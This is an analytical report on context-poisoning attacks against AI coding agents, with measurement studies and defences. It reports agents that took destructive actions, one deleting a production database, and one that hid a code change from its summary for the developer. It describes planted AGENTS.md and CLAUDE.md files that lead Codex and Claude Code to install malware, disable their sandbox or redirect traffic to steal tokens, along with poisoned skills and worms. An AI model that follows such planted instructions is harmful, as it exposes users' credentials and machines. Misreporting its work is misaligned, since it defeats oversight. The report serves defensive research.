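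Forever built a web page to show that this route works, and the news site BleepingComputer tried it and received a harmless file. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), BleepingComputer found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox by default save such a file without asking and show a notification, while Brave asks first. It is unknown whether the customer's file arrived this way, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume it did. A program already on the machine could also have written the file, or the user could have unpacked it from an archive without noticing.

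David writes that the campaign behind function-color, which the security company Checkmarx named MALFEX, delivers malware to Windows, but the instructions in the AGENTS.md file used a program that starts jobs on macOS. The attacker may have added a new delivery method to an old package without checking that they were compatible, in which case the installation might have done little on a Mac. Alternatively, the package may have contained something for Macs that the published descriptions of the campaign don't cover.

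The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder, although Forever Security tells company managers that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents there to tidy the folder or to work on a file they have just downloaded. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started from that folder more than 1,300 times. Both figures come from Forever alone. The share of people at risk could be much smaller than half, because if a customer is a company with hundreds of developers, one developer with this habit would be enough to count it.

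Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. An agent browsing on its own could visit the hostile page and trigger the download with nobody watching the screen. The file would then stay dormant until a session starts in the folder.

### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

Forever's researchers ran the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine, using Codex, for which the attacker had written it. The accounts by David and in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* together give the following sequence:

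1. The user opens Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
2. Codex loads the file, which is 13 KB long and consists mostly of routine advice.
3. Before starting on the user's task, Codex adds an MCP server for "project tools" to its own settings, as the file directs.
4. The command that starts this server installs the malicious package. It goes through macOS's job launcher, which keeps the installation outside Codex's control.

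The file also contains instructions for Codex to start a second session with both approval requests and the sandbox turned off. Codex starts the servers listed in its settings when it launches, so the second session presumably lets the attack finish without waiting for the user to reopen Codex.

Codex ran the package in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these, the researchers had substituted a harmless package that opened the calculator, and they used the real malware only once. They attribute the high rate to the file's length and dull tone, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. The attacker evidently wrote the text with some care, perhaps after several tries, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with rewording suggest.

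The researchers wrote their own attack for Claude Code. They put a CLAUDE.md file in the folder, with an instruction to change the web address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The file described the new address as the company's internal gateway, but it belonged to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. Donenfeld and Vanunu had exploited the same setting in 2025, but through a flaw that Anthropic could fix. In Forever's attack, the agent changes the setting itself because the text it read gave a reason to.

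Claude Code's requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers captured and used to take over the account. Running code on the victim's machine was harder because it usually required the user to start Claude Code in the folder again. The researchers' server could then pose as the model and send commands. They also tried to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which connects through the new address immediately. This let them run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests.

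The researchers say that Claude was much harder to fool than Codex. The rates of 90% and 50% don't measure that difference, because the first comes from a text that a criminal wrote to get a package installed, and the second comes from a text that Forever's researchers wrote to divert traffic.

### What remains after the session

Either attack can outlast the file that started it. Codex changes settings that apply to the whole machine, so every later Codex session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens. Deleting the AGENTS.md in Downloads removes the instruction but leaves the new server in place. In the terms of Li, Cui and colleagues, the scope of the attacker's text has widened from one folder to all of the user's projects.

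An attacker can use a stolen login token from another computer, and Anthropic's service will treat the attacker as the user. Deleting the file and restoring the settings doesn't prevent this, so the researchers advise replacing the token, Help Net Security reports. How much an attacker can do with a token depends on its permissions and how long it stays valid.

Forever presents the case as a kind of attack that the industry had not documented. The use of the Downloads folder was new, but testers had planted instruction files before. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration from earlier in 2026 in which the company's security testers hid code in a software library that a project used. When Codex set up the project, the library detected Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions by adding a five-minute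 delay to the program it was working on and leaving the change out of its summary for the developer.

The Forever case is one of the clearest real-world examples of context poisoning, because an attacker wrote standing instructions for an agent and the agent began to carry out the harmful step. But the case involves only one machine, and the evidence comes from a company that sells the kind of monitoring that caught the attack.

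### Worms that edit agents' settings

NVIDIA's library was a test, but by then criminals had released malware that changed coding agents' files. In February 2026, the security company Socket found a worm, malware that spreads by itself, in at least 19 npm packages and named the campaign SANDWORM_MODE. The worm added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026). The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud credentials and .env files in a local folder, from which the worm could later send them out.

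The worm used Invariant Labs' tool poisoning in a live attack. Invariant Labs had assumed that a user would connect the malicious server, but the worm connected it without asking. As in the Nx attack, the agent's help was partly redundant because the worm also searched for credentials itself. The poisoned server could still be useful to the attacker later, because a developer who removed the npm package without checking the agent's settings could leave the server's entry behind. Socket thought the attackers were still developing the worm because several functions, including one that deletes the user's files, were switched off.

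Miasma, another live worm, used a more direct method. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), by the software supply chain security company SafeDep, dates this wave to June 3. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that the worm put a command to launch the same malware in seven configuration files, covering Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and three package managers. According to SafeDep, these files run commands automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs a project's libraries. Miasma therefore targeted the harness rather than the model, and is more like the Git flaws than the file in Downloads. The two worms show why counting attacks on "AI coding agents" is not the same as counting context poisoning attacks.

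### The dispute over trust prompts

For most attacks on projects and folders, whether a vendor treats a report as a flaw to fix depends on what the user agreed to by trusting the folder. The security consultancy NCC Group writes that, before it began its research on coding agents, it was hard to tell which attacks vendors would regard as "by design" and which as a breach they were responsible for.

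In February 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, asked three vendors about a behaviour it had found in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The tools ask once whether to trust a folder, then accept later changes to its settings without asking again. An attacker using a colleague's stolen account could therefore add a command to a project that a developer had trusted months before. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that all three vendors confirmed the behaviour but declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also warned that if the tool asked about every change, users would tire of the questions and stop reading them. Google said the behaviour was intended.

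The vendors' position has some merit. Anyone who can change a project's settings can usually change its code too, and a developer who runs the project's tests will run that code. OpenAI similarly told NVIDIA that the planted AGENTS.md added no significant risk beyond that of using a compromised library.

Mindgard replies that a user who accepts the prompt sees the folder as it is that day, and that the prompt doesn't mention changes by people who may join the project later. A reviewer can also miss one altered word in a settings file when forty files have changed. Mindgard proposes that the harness store a hash of each settings file when the user trusts the folder, and show what has changed if the hash no longer matches. It expects few extra prompts, because such settings seldom change. Cursor introduced a similar check in 2025, and Microsoft documents one for Visual Studio Code.

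Forever's researchers found that a project opened in Codex, Visual Studio Code or Claude Desktop could read files anywhere on the disk after one click on a link. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed to the trust prompt, but Forever objects that users have no real choice. Weizman told Help Net Security, in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, that refusing trust makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Mindgard partly supports him, saying that an agent without the user's trust typically becomes read-only or doesn't work as expected. But neither company says how many users refuse, so Weizman's claim about "everyone" is an impression.

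Vendors have not applied their position consistently, as their responses show.

| Problem, and who reported it | Vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed settings take effect without a new question (Mindgard) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Closed as not a bug |
| A library writes an AGENTS.md (NVIDIA) | OpenAI | Acknowledged, but judged no significant added risk |
| A cloned repository runs commands before the trust prompt (Manifold) | Cursor | Fixed within three days, then closed as having no security impact |
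| A project file reads the whole disk (Forever Security, according to Help Net Security) | Anthropic | Declined, but accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day later |
| The same | Microsoft | Declined, with no fix by October 29 |
| The same | OpenAI | No reply or fix by October 29 |

Forever and the vendors disagree less about the Downloads case than this dispute suggests. Forever says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That concedes too much, because the argument that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents rests on the assumption that the people who can change it are colleagues whose work someone reviews. No one reviews what websites save to Downloads. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from that folder, or ask the user before loading one that the operating system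 has marked as coming from the internet.

Mindgard's hash check would also help if vendors extended it from settings to instruction files. The user would then have been asked about a new AGENTS.md in a folder where nobody had written one, although the question would have displayed 13 KB of dull engineering advice with the harmful part near the end. The check would be less useful in an active project, because teams edit instruction files more often than settings, and OpenAI's concern about tired users would matter more.

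No version of the trust prompt covers text that the agent reads later as part of its task. In July, researchers at the AI Now Institute recommended a hostile program in a project's README, and Claude Code and Codex started it while running in modes that approve most commands automatically. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that this demonstration triggered no trust prompt, since a README is an ordinary text file that nearly every project contains.

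## How far the campaigns have grown

In early February 2026, several security companies estimated how much of ClawHub was malicious. Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%. Bitdefender put the share at about 17%, while the cases Snyk confirmed by hand came to 1.9%. SlowMist warned its clients about 472 skills. The highest share is nine times the lowest, and the companies were mostly counting different things. Growth can't explain the gap, because they examined much the same registry at about the same time. The researchers behind nearly every later figure were also mostly counting different things.

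### One scan with three results

Snyk's study shows the effect of definitions most clearly, because all its figures come from one scan. It covered ClawHub, including skills the registry had already removed, and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Of the 3,984 skills analysed:

- 1,467 (36.8%) had a security flaw of some kind
- 534 (13.4%) had a critical flaw
- 76 (1.9%) turned out to be malicious when a person checked them

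Only the 76 are confirmed attacks. The first group includes skills that read web pages or have access to a bank account, although that may be the skill's purpose. A critical flaw means prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, and the scanner can treat a program from an unfamiliar GitHub account as suspicious.

Snyk (2026) nevertheless announced the study with a headline citing "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. According to a table in the same announcement, the prompt injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, or about 100. Straiker, another company that sells security for agents, has since repeated the headline claim, writing that Snyk found prompt injection payloads in roughly a third of the packages.

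The announcement also gives 10.9% as the share of ClawHub's skills that contain passwords or keys. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give 0.7% in both the technical report on the same scan and a later summary, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. The 10.9% may be a copying error, since it is also the figure for suspicious downloads.

The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the researchers didn't have time to review every skill the scanner flagged. But they counted a skill again each time it reappeared under a new name or author, so the number of different attacks could be much smaller.

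Snyk argues that its figures show "real risk, not scanner noise", because the critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 popular ones. This test is weak because the researchers had found the malicious skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged, so the detectors were bound to do well on them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only for their hand-picked test set.

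### Surveys that count weaknesses

The most widely cited academic figure is 26.1%, the share of skills in which a scanner found at least one of 14 patterns it classified as vulnerabilities. It comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested skills worded as compliance rules. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and SkillsMP. They scanned the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and skills whose repositories had disappeared. Li and colleagues cite the percentage as if it applied to all 42,447.

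Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code and habits that could enable harm, because their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which version of a software library it needs. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4%, because they deliberately do much of what malware does.

About 5.2% of the skills, or some 1,600, had patterns that the researchers said strongly suggest malicious intent. But the later study *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The samples differ, and the earlier survey may have missed malware that was already gone, since it excluded 7,353 skills with deleted repositories. Even so, most of the suspicious patterns probably had an innocent explanation.

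AIR, the company that got its own fake skill past the scanners, looked for skills that rely on instructions from outside sources. Li and colleagues report that it found 17,822 such skills among 142,836 (12.5%), with 6.7 million combined installs. These skills could turn harmful if the outside page changed, as AIR's did, but the survey doesn't show that anyone has exploited them.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) used a better sample than most studies. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP on February 12, with 170,226 current and past skills, and drew a random tenth. They searched these 17,022 skills for code and text that handles credentials, ran the candidates in a sandbox with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results.

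They found 520 skills (3.1%) that exposed credentials. In 437 of these, the author had been careless, most often by printing a key while debugging. The harness puts printed output into the agent's context, where anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve the key. The other 83 skills, 0.5% of the sample, were malicious. Because the sample was random, this suggests that SkillsMP had roughly 830 such skills. That estimate leaves out malicious skills that don't touch credentials, and it counts copies separately. One malicious payload appeared in 330 files under 15 skill names.

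Figures for MCP servers need the same care. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In 2026 the security company Noma checked hundreds of popular servers and skills for eight risky capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). The most common was the ability to change data, which many useful tools need. Noma's examples of real damage include an agent that deleted a company's production database with no attacker involved.

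*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) comes closer to measuring what an attacker could exploit. The researchers installed 633 real skills on several agents and found that in 25.1% of 2,963 runs, outside content reached an operation that an attacker could misuse. They turned 15 of the skills into complete attacks with small edits. They state that the 25.1% measures exposure and doesn't mean the original skills were malicious.

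### How many alarms are false

Registries' own scanners produce the highest figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a smaller marketplace, SkillsDirectory.

The researchers suspected that most of these alarms were false, because a scanner checks only the skill and not the project around it. A skill that uploads files to a server looks dangerous on its own but makes sense in a backup program. They examined 2,887 flagged skills whose GitHub projects were available, scoring how well each skill matched its project and how established the project was. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage doesn't apply to all 238,180 skills they had collected.

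Their method probably clears too many skills of suspicion. The operator of the Paperclip campaign copied the whole Paperclip project, so the skills would have matched the project around them, although the new account might have lowered the score. ClawHub also hosts skills itself, so a malicious skill that exists only there, like many that attackers uploaded in February, may have no GitHub project to compare it with.

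In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues collected ClawHub's audit reports and found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. They also rechecked the collections of malicious skills that other researchers use to test scanners. They confirmed 95 of the 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* as malicious. Removing duplicates reduced the 703 skills in MalSkillBench to 193, of which they confirmed 148 as malicious. They judged the remaining skills in both collections harmless, risky without bad intent, or unclear.

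Their results also show that the number of flagged skills is a poor measure of attacks. The most accurate detector they tested missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If it scanned the 85,130 skills they found on ClawHub, and one in a thousand was malicious, it would catch about 79 of the 85 malicious skills and raise about 5,360 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If the number of malicious skills doubled, total alarms would rise by only about 1.4%. A registry could easily miss that increase, and updating its scanner could change the total by more.

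### Ox Security's study of flagged components

The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of its *Plug and Pray* report. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. It found code that runs during installation or loading in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. The magazine also reports that 44%, apparently of the flagged skills, contained instructions to send data out.

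These percentages describe only the components that Ox already considered suspicious. The summary doesn't include the number of those components, so the percentages can't show how common the attacks are. If Ox had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 skills, 26% would mean 260 skills with hostile instructions, or 0.26% of the total. If it had flagged 10,000, the share would be 2.6%.

Ox concludes that instructions have become a new attack path and are more prevalent than malicious code in some ecosystems. This comparison is less striking for skills because installing one normally just copies a folder, so code has little opportunity to run during installation. Malicious code in a skill usually runs later, when the agent uses the skill. An instruction to send data out can also be legitimate, since a skill for e-mail or backups needs one.

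Another finding, which seems to concern MCP servers, is that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. This suggests that most attackers, unlike AIR and the Paperclip operator, don't publish a clean version first. But the first version Ox observed may not be the first one published, so some of these servers could have started clean and changed before July. The study also covers a single four-month period, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

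### What would show growth

The main counts, in order of date, don't form a series.

| Date of the data | Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | Any of 14 vulnerability patterns | 26.1% |
| February 2026 | Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| February 2026 | Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills | Malicious skills | About 17% |
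| February 2026 | SlowMist | ClawHub skills | Skills it warned clients about | 472 |
| February 2026 | Snyk | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | Any flaw; critical flaw; confirmed malicious | 1,467 (36.8%); 534 (13.4%); 76 (1.9%) |
| February 2026 | Chen and colleagues | 17,022 random skills from SkillsMP | Exposed credentials; malicious among these | 520 (3.1%); 83 (0.5%) |
| March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged skills with a GitHub project | Still suspicious in context | 15 (0.52%) |
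| 2026 | AIR, according to Li and colleagues | 142,836 skills | Reliance on outside instructions | 17,822 (12.5%) |
| July to October 2026 | Ox Security | Flagged skills among 542,207 components | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% |
| By November 2026 | Yang and colleagues | 84,560 ClawHub audit reports | Scanner advises against installing | 45.8% |

Measuring growth requires applying one definition and one method to comparable samples at two or more dates. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of skills in March and SkillSpector advised against 45.8% by November, but these are different scanners with different rules, so the similar results may be a coincidence. Snyk's later summary repeats the February counts, so it isn't a second measurement.

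A researcher could still make the comparison retrospectively. ClawHub's public repositories preserved many skills that the registry had removed, so the researcher could run one detector on all of them and group the results by upload date. Web archives would allow the same test for hidden instructions on web pages, because they keep dated copies of pages that have since changed. Such a scan would have to separate attacks from jokes and researchers' experiments. It would count attempted attacks but would not show whether any agent had followed the instructions.

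Measuring growth also requires comparable samples. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes a scan of 6,309 listings on SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August. The researchers left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so their results can't be compared with Koi's audit of a whole registry. They found that publishers averaged 4.1 listings in the SkillsMP sample and 1.7 in the ClawHub sample. Because a few accounts are responsible for so many malicious skills, counting operators would measure growth better than counting skills.

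### More attacks, more skills or more people looking

The number of reported malicious skills is *R* = *N* × *m* × *d*, where *N* is the number of skills, *m* is the share that are malicious, and *d* is the share of those that people find and report. A rise in *R* shows that at least one of the three has risen, but not which.

The number of skills in registries, *N*, has certainly risen. ClawHub had 2,857 skills when Koi audited it and 18,412 on March 9, and Yang and colleagues later found 85,130. SkillsMP had 15,082 in the December 2025 survey and now indexes more than four million skill files, although many may be copies. The 341 malicious skills that Koi found made up 11.9% of ClawHub at the time, but would make up only 0.4% of a registry of 85,130. Reports of malicious skills could therefore have become more frequent while the risk from installing a random skill fell.

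More people are also looking for malicious skills. ClawHub and skills.sh now use several scanners each, although SkillsMP still has none, and companies and universities have published a series of audits. Many of the early reports covered the same campaign. Koi attributed 335 skills to ClawHavoc, and Li and colleagues now attribute at least 1,184 to it. The attackers may have uploaded more after Koi's audit, but investigators may also have found older uploads or defined the campaign more broadly.

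The evidence that attacks increased is strongest for the turn of 2026. Upload dates show that attackers published the several hundred malicious skills in ClawHub's first wave within about a week, so better detection can't explain them. Snyk observed daily submissions rise from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February, though some of those were the attackers' own.

Whether the campaigns grew after February depends on the measure. The first wave still has the most malicious skills in the published record, since Unit 42 later found five live skills and the Paperclip operator used six. July has by far the most installs, with counters totaling 1.7 million, though that total isn't a count of people. Methods were most varied in the second half of the year, but many of the new ones were researchers' demonstrations. Criminals clearly use context poisoning more than they did in 2025, but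 these figures don't show whether the number of attacks kept rising after the first wave.

### The missing victims

Counts of victims would be better evidence of how far the campaigns have grown than counts of skills, and an ordinary malware campaign shows that victims can sometimes be counted. In November 2026, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials began adding a credential-stealing script to other people's repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, and the malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories. Aikido could count the accounts because the attacker had first tested each stolen credential by opening a public proposal to change the code, and most of those proposals were still open.

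A poisoned skill rarely leaves such a trail. The agent runs the command on a private computer, and the stolen files go straight to the attacker's server. If somebody misuses a cloud key two months later, its owner may be unable to trace the theft to a skill. The skill audits don't report how many people lost credentials or how much money was lost. Journalists and vendors tend to cite install counts instead. TechRadar wrote of "more victims than ever" based on installs, without an earlier victim count for comparison.

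Most of the companies that publish these figures sell protection against the attacks. Snyk's announcement, for example, recommends its own scanner, which gained support for skills the same day. This doesn't make the companies' findings false, and other researchers could check the skills that Koi and Snyk named, many of which registries removed. A commercial interest is more likely to influence which number a company puts in the headline, as when Snyk chose 1,467 over 76. Academic researchers have an interest too, since a paper on a new scanner is easier to publish if the problem looks large.

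The campaigns could have done a lot of harm even though no victims have been counted. Atomic Stealer and the Paperclip malware both worked when researchers ran them, and attackers have no reason to report successful thefts. The registries' install records could help count victims if they separated installs by people from those by automated systems and showed who had received the poisoned version, but investigators would still have to find out whose agent ran the command.

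## What limits the damage

A poisoned skill or instruction file leads to theft only if somebody installs it or opens the folder containing it, the harness loads it, the model follows it, and the resulting command reaches something worth stealing, such as a key. Defences exist for each step, but all of them have gaps, and most of those for the early steps depend on somebody recognising the attacker's text.

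### Before loading: fewer skills and fixed versions

The simplest precaution is to install few skills. In the random sample of SkillsMP that Chen and colleagues examined, about 0.5% of skills were malicious. Picking five skills at random from that registry would give a user a 2.4% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, and picking fifty would give a 22% chance. Real users don't pick at random, so their risk could be higher or lower. Even unused skills carry some risk, because their descriptions stay in the system prompt, where the skills' authors can influence the agent.

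A user can also pin a skill to one version. The user, or a company's security team, reviews the skill once and stores a hash of its files, and the harness won't load the skill if the hash no longer matches. Li and colleagues propose making this part of the skill format, so that approval covers only the exact files reviewed and not later changes. A pin from July 5 would have kept the poisoned setup document away from users of the copied Paperclip skills, which Zenity Labs found clean until July 11. A pin from July 12 would have preserved the poisoned version, so pinning helps only if the reviewer catches any poisoning already present.

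Pinning requires users to review every update, and users with thirty skills will soon approve updates without reading them. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when an update changes the skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. That requires software to predict behaviour from text, which the registries' scanners already do poorly. Measuring how much text changed would be easier but would miss an attack that fits in one line.

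A pin has the same gap as a registry's scan, because it covers only the files in the package. Before using the skill later, the harness checks that the package still has the same hash as when the user reviewed it. The check doesn't cover outside content that the package tells the agent to fetch, so the hash of AIR's skill would have stayed the same throughout the experiment.

The same gap exists for code. Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep in which a script named a Python library without specifying its version. When a reviewer read the script, the library was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would download it without any change to the skill's own files.

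The pin closes the gap only if it covers everything the skill makes the agent run as code or follow as instructions. Authors can easily pin libraries by adding a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each one. For instructions, the author can copy the documentation page into the package, where the hash covers it, and the harness can block instructions from anywhere else. Blocking them would disrupt many legitimate skills, since AIR's survey found thousands that rely on outside instructions. Some skills also need live data, such as share prices, which can't be pinned.

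Li and colleagues also want registries to verify publishers' identities and require publishers to sign their skills. A signature would have distinguished the fake Paperclip account from the real project, but it would not have stopped AIR, whose skill got into a respected collection through the normal review.

### At loading: labels for origin and authority

A harness has a record of where each piece of text it loads came from. It can label the text with its origin and the authority it should have, then use the label to determine what the text may change. Li, Cui and colleagues give each source a role *ρ* and a scope *σ*. In those terms, a safe harness would let text from source *j* alter source *k* only if *ρ*ₖ ≤ *ρ*ⱼ and *σ*ₖ ≤ *σ*ⱼ. A web page could then never add a line to an instruction file. Every attack path the researchers tested would break this rule.

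The rule is hard to enforce because the agent does the writing. If an agent edits AGENTS.md an hour after reading a web page, the harness treats this as an ordinary file edit and has no record of whether the new line came from the user's request or from the page. As a precaution, a harness could give everything the agent writes after reading outside text the same low authority as that text, and ask the user before any of it enters an instruction file, a settings file or memory. Coding agents read outside text constantly, but they edit these files much less often than code, so users might tolerate the number of questions.

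The check also has to cover every way of changing the file. Gemini CLI's sandbox was meant to confine the agent's changes to the project folder, but Li, Cui and colleagues found that the agent could still call a built-in tool that saves memories for all of the user's projects. An instruction in an untrusted repository could therefore reach later sessions in other projects even with the sandbox on.

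Defenders often don't know which sources to guard. Of the 282 sources the researchers verified, 97 were in configuration files and 38 came from the agent's surroundings, such as folder names. The researchers want vendors to publish a context manifest that lists every source a harness loads, along with each source's role and scope. A company could use the manifest to decide which files to lock or monitor, though the manifest wouldn't block anything by itself.

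According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, Forcepoint proposes using software to score each memory for risk. The system could then reject a risky memory, quarantine it, ask the user about it or mark it as untrusted. ITPro gives no test results, and similar trust scores failed in Sunil and colleagues' tests.

Marking a note's origin is more promising because software doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. If an assistant records that its note about a booking provider came from a web page, it can check the provider before paying. But the label must stay with the text in storage, or a forged record can go undetected, as in the ElizaOS experiment.

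User confirmation works well when the user isn't the attacker. Someone who clicked a "Summarize with AI" button would probably have noticed something was wrong if they then had to approve a note calling the company a trusted source. In MINJA, the attacker is the user and would approve the false record, which would then enter the memory shared with other users. To guard against this, a second person needs to review new records, or each user needs a separate memory.

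### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A model can disregard a label, but CaMeL, which stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' tests, enforces the separation in software. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the web pages, e-mails and files and returns the values the program needs.

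Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to the person named at the end. The privileged model plans to open the notes, extract the address, and send the file there. A hostile paragraph in the notes can't add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read them. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tracks the source of each value, and a strict policy can block anything sent to an address taken from an untrusted file, though here that would include the user's honest request.

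*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. When nobody attacked, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 56 of 97 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it. Under attack, it completed 37.05% with CaMeL and 44.48% without, but CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 33.29% to 1.71%. Llama 3.1 8B completed one more task with CaMeL than without it when nobody attacked.

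The drop was much larger in Choi and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, where CaMeL's strict version more than halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. The stricter policy explains part of the difference. A more capable model probably also completes more tasks that require choosing the next step based on what it has just read, and a fixed plan prevents it from doing those tasks. If so, the results for small models understate how much CaMeL would reduce task completion for the best models.

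CaMeL is less useful against text that an agent loads as instructions. If the harness gives the privileged model a project's AGENTS.md or a skill along with the request, whoever wrote that file helps write the plan. Withholding skills from the privileged model would defeat their purpose, because a skill is mainly a procedure to follow. CaMeL could still keep a hostile web page from adding a line to an instruction file, since the page can't add that edit to the plan.

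### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model anyone can download, to rank instructions by their role. He et al. attacked it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with two programs, TAP and GENETIC, which rewrote the hostile text after each failure and made up to about 250 attempts per task. TAP succeeded on 50% of the tasks and GENETIC on 92.5%.

Developers can harden a model further by collecting texts that fool it and training it to resist them. A study by He and colleagues found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against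 three new attacks. The strongest of these succeeded on 47.5% of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, but on only 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The copy trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons.

The researchers' explanation is that the generators kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Their own method, PIPETTE, which they published in November 2026, works in two stages:

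1. An attack generator earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a trick that the collection doesn't yet contain.
2. The agent trains on the collected attacks. Before each action, it learns to check whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether the planned action serves a goal that the user set.

Standard attacks, which the attacker writes in advance and doesn't adapt, then succeeded in an average of 0.48% of AgentDojo tests with Qwen3-4B and 0.43% with Llama 3.1 8B. On a second benchmark, the rates were 0.70% and 0.50%. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 tasks without an attack, three more than before. Attacks that adapted to the model over about 250 tries did better:

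| Model | Protection | TAP succeeded on | GENETIC succeeded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, an earlier training method | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in ranking only | 50% | 92.5% |
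| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The 40 tasks were a hard test because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already fooled an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. But the programs that rewrote the attacks used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often. The sample is also small. The 10% rate for GPT-OSS-20B represents four successes in 40 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 24%.

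In all these tests, the attacker could add text only to material that the agent read for its task. The tests by He and colleagues exclude changes to the system prompt, the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, so they measure resistance to poisoned content but not to poisoned instruction files. Li and colleagues argue that ranking instructions by trust gives no protection against a malicious SKILL.md, because its text already has the trusted rank.

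That may be too pessimistic about PIPETTE's second check, since uploading a private key doesn't serve a request to edit a presentation, whatever the instruction's rank. But a model trained this way might also have trouble with legitimate skills. SKILL.md usually arrives as a tool result, so a model that disregards every instruction in tool results would have to make an exception for skills, and the exception would also cover malicious ones.

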